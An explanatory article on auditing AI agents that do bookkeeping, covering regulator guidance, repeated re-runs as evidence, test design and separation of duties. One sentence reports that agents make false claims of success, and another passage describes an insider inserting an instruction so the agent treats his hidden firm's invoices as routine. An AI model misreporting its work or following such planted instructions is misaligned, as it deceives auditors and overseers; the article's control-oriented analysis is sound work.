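American regulators have given little specific guidance on auditing AI agents. In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the agency had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed guidance on validating AI models and documenting their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The PCAOB's recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not cover AI specifically, and firms assume that older standards permit its use, as the accountants' society CalCPA explains.

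Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 dozens of comment letters had urged the PCAOB to put AI near the top of its agenda. The board then invited comments on future standards until 7 August, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026). Much of this discussion concerns auditors' own use of AI. An auditor whose client uses a data-entry agent still has to use judgement in applying the existing rules.

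### What is easier with an agent

Some evidence is much easier to get from an agent than from a clerk. A good audit trail covers everything the agent read and did, and nobody has such a record for a clerk. But even a complete log doesn't prove why the agent acted as it did.

The auditor can also rerun the same case. She restores a copy of the ledger as it stood on 30 November and has the agent book invoice 1187 a hundred times, with the same message each time. A clerk would remember the invoice after the first attempt, so later attempts would not be independent. If the message was "book this as usual" and the agent chooses repairs in 70 runs and office equipment in 30, the original mistake was not a one-off, and similar messages will probably cause more.

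She can then change one thing at a time. If she removes the six earlier Harrow invoices from the copy and the agent chooses repairs in only 5 runs out of 100, those invoices strongly influence its choice. This is better evidence than the agent's own explanation, but it only covers the re-runs. The original run may have chosen the same account for a different reason.

If the agent chooses office equipment in all 100 re-runs, the auditor still can't rule out that it chose repairs in the original run. It may choose repairs only once in 200 runs, or the re-runs may use a different setting from the original. A faithful re-run needs the same model, instructions, saved notes and tool replies, but the vendor may have withdrawn the model before the audit.

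An auditor can also give an agent a nearly unlimited number of test cases. The auditor can produce a thousand invoices with different layouts, dates and currencies and have the agent process them overnight in a copy of the ledger, which no clerk would tolerate. However, somebody has to know the right answer for each invoice, and the cases cover only faults that somebody thought of. *AS 2201* tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that staff can't predict them. This also applies to agents, because the people who configure an agent could adjust it to pass a familiar set of tests.

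A clerk may hide a mistake to avoid blame, and colleagues may hesitate to report him. An agent has no career to protect, so colleagues can report its mistakes freely and the auditor can search all its work without accusing anyone. But agents also make false claims of success, whatever the cause. The manager who chose the agent may want to play down its errors out of embarrassment, so the auditor should get the logs and the ledger directly rather than through him.

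### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no one person or system may request, approve, record and check the same transaction. A clerk who wants to pay himself through a false supplier then needs an accomplice, and someone else has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

An agent with a broad login could add a supplier, enter its invoice, approve the payment and reconcile the bank account. Dividing these jobs among four agents does not necessarily solve the problem. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, told CFO Upside that several agents may not provide independent oversight if they share permissions or weaknesses. For example, if all four rely on the same supplier list, they could all accept the same false bank details.

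A company that pays Harrow might divide the work like this.

| Duty | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | A purchasing clerk, after calling the supplier |
| Authorise the invoice | The manager |
| Record the invoice and prepare the payment | The agent |
| Release the payment | The finance director |
| Reconcile the ledger with outside records | An accountant who does none of the above |
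| Change the agent's model, instructions or permissions | An administrator who approves no entries |

The agent can prepare a payment but not release it. Berkon sets the same limit, and she would keep human approval or several independent authorisations for large or unusual payments.

No clerk has a duty closely equivalent to that of the administrator who writes an agent's instructions and can thereby influence every entry without touching the ledger. Suppose an accountant who secretly owns a firm called Fenwick Consulting is allowed to both edit the instructions and approve drafts. He adds a line telling the agent to treat Fenwick's invoices as routine professional fees, then approves each draft. The agent has followed its instructions and every entry has an approver, but the same person changed the instructions and approved the entries.

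Quiambao recommends separating the employees who configure AI tools from those who approve the accounting results. The auditor can test this by comparing the list of people who can change the agent with the list of people who can approve its entries, and nobody should appear on both. She should also check that a second person approved each change to the instructions, since an administrator working alone could add the same line about Fenwick.

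Small companies may not have five people for the other duties. *AS 2201* accepts that they may have too few accounting staff to separate duties fully and may use other controls, which the auditor then has to evaluate. For example, the owner could download the bank statement herself each month, or an outside bookkeeper could approve changes to the agent's instructions. Replacing two clerks with an agent can make the shortage worse, because the company may lose the person who checked the other's work.

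### Who answers for a wrong entry

The finance chief of Aptitude Software told CFO Upside that if AI produces a wrong number, his name, not the vendor's, is on the financial statements. The finance chief therefore answers to the board, but the company also needs to know where the error arose to decide who should correct it and prevent it from happening again.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it inside the company |
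|---|---|
| The manager typed the wrong account | The manager |
| The agent followed an outdated standing rule | The person responsible for standing rules |
| The agent misread an invoice and posted it without review | The person who allowed it to post without review |
| The approver accepted a wrong amount that was on her screen | The approver, if she had time to read it |
| The screen did not show the account | The person who designed the approval step |
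| The vendor changed the model and errors rose | The agent's owner, who may have a claim against the vendor |

An approver needs enough time to review each draft and the authority to reject it. A company that gives a manager 14 seconds per draft can blame her for the errors she misses, but the next manager will miss them too. *AS 2201* tells auditors to check that whoever performs a control has the authority and competence to do so effectively. A junior employee who can click "approve" but cannot reject a draft does not meet that test, even if her name is on every entry.

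Each agent therefore needs a named owner who can switch it off, or change its settings with the second person's approval. The company should record who owned the agent and when, along with the agent's settings. An auditor who finds entry 501 in March can then ask the person who was in charge on 30 November, even if someone else has since taken over.
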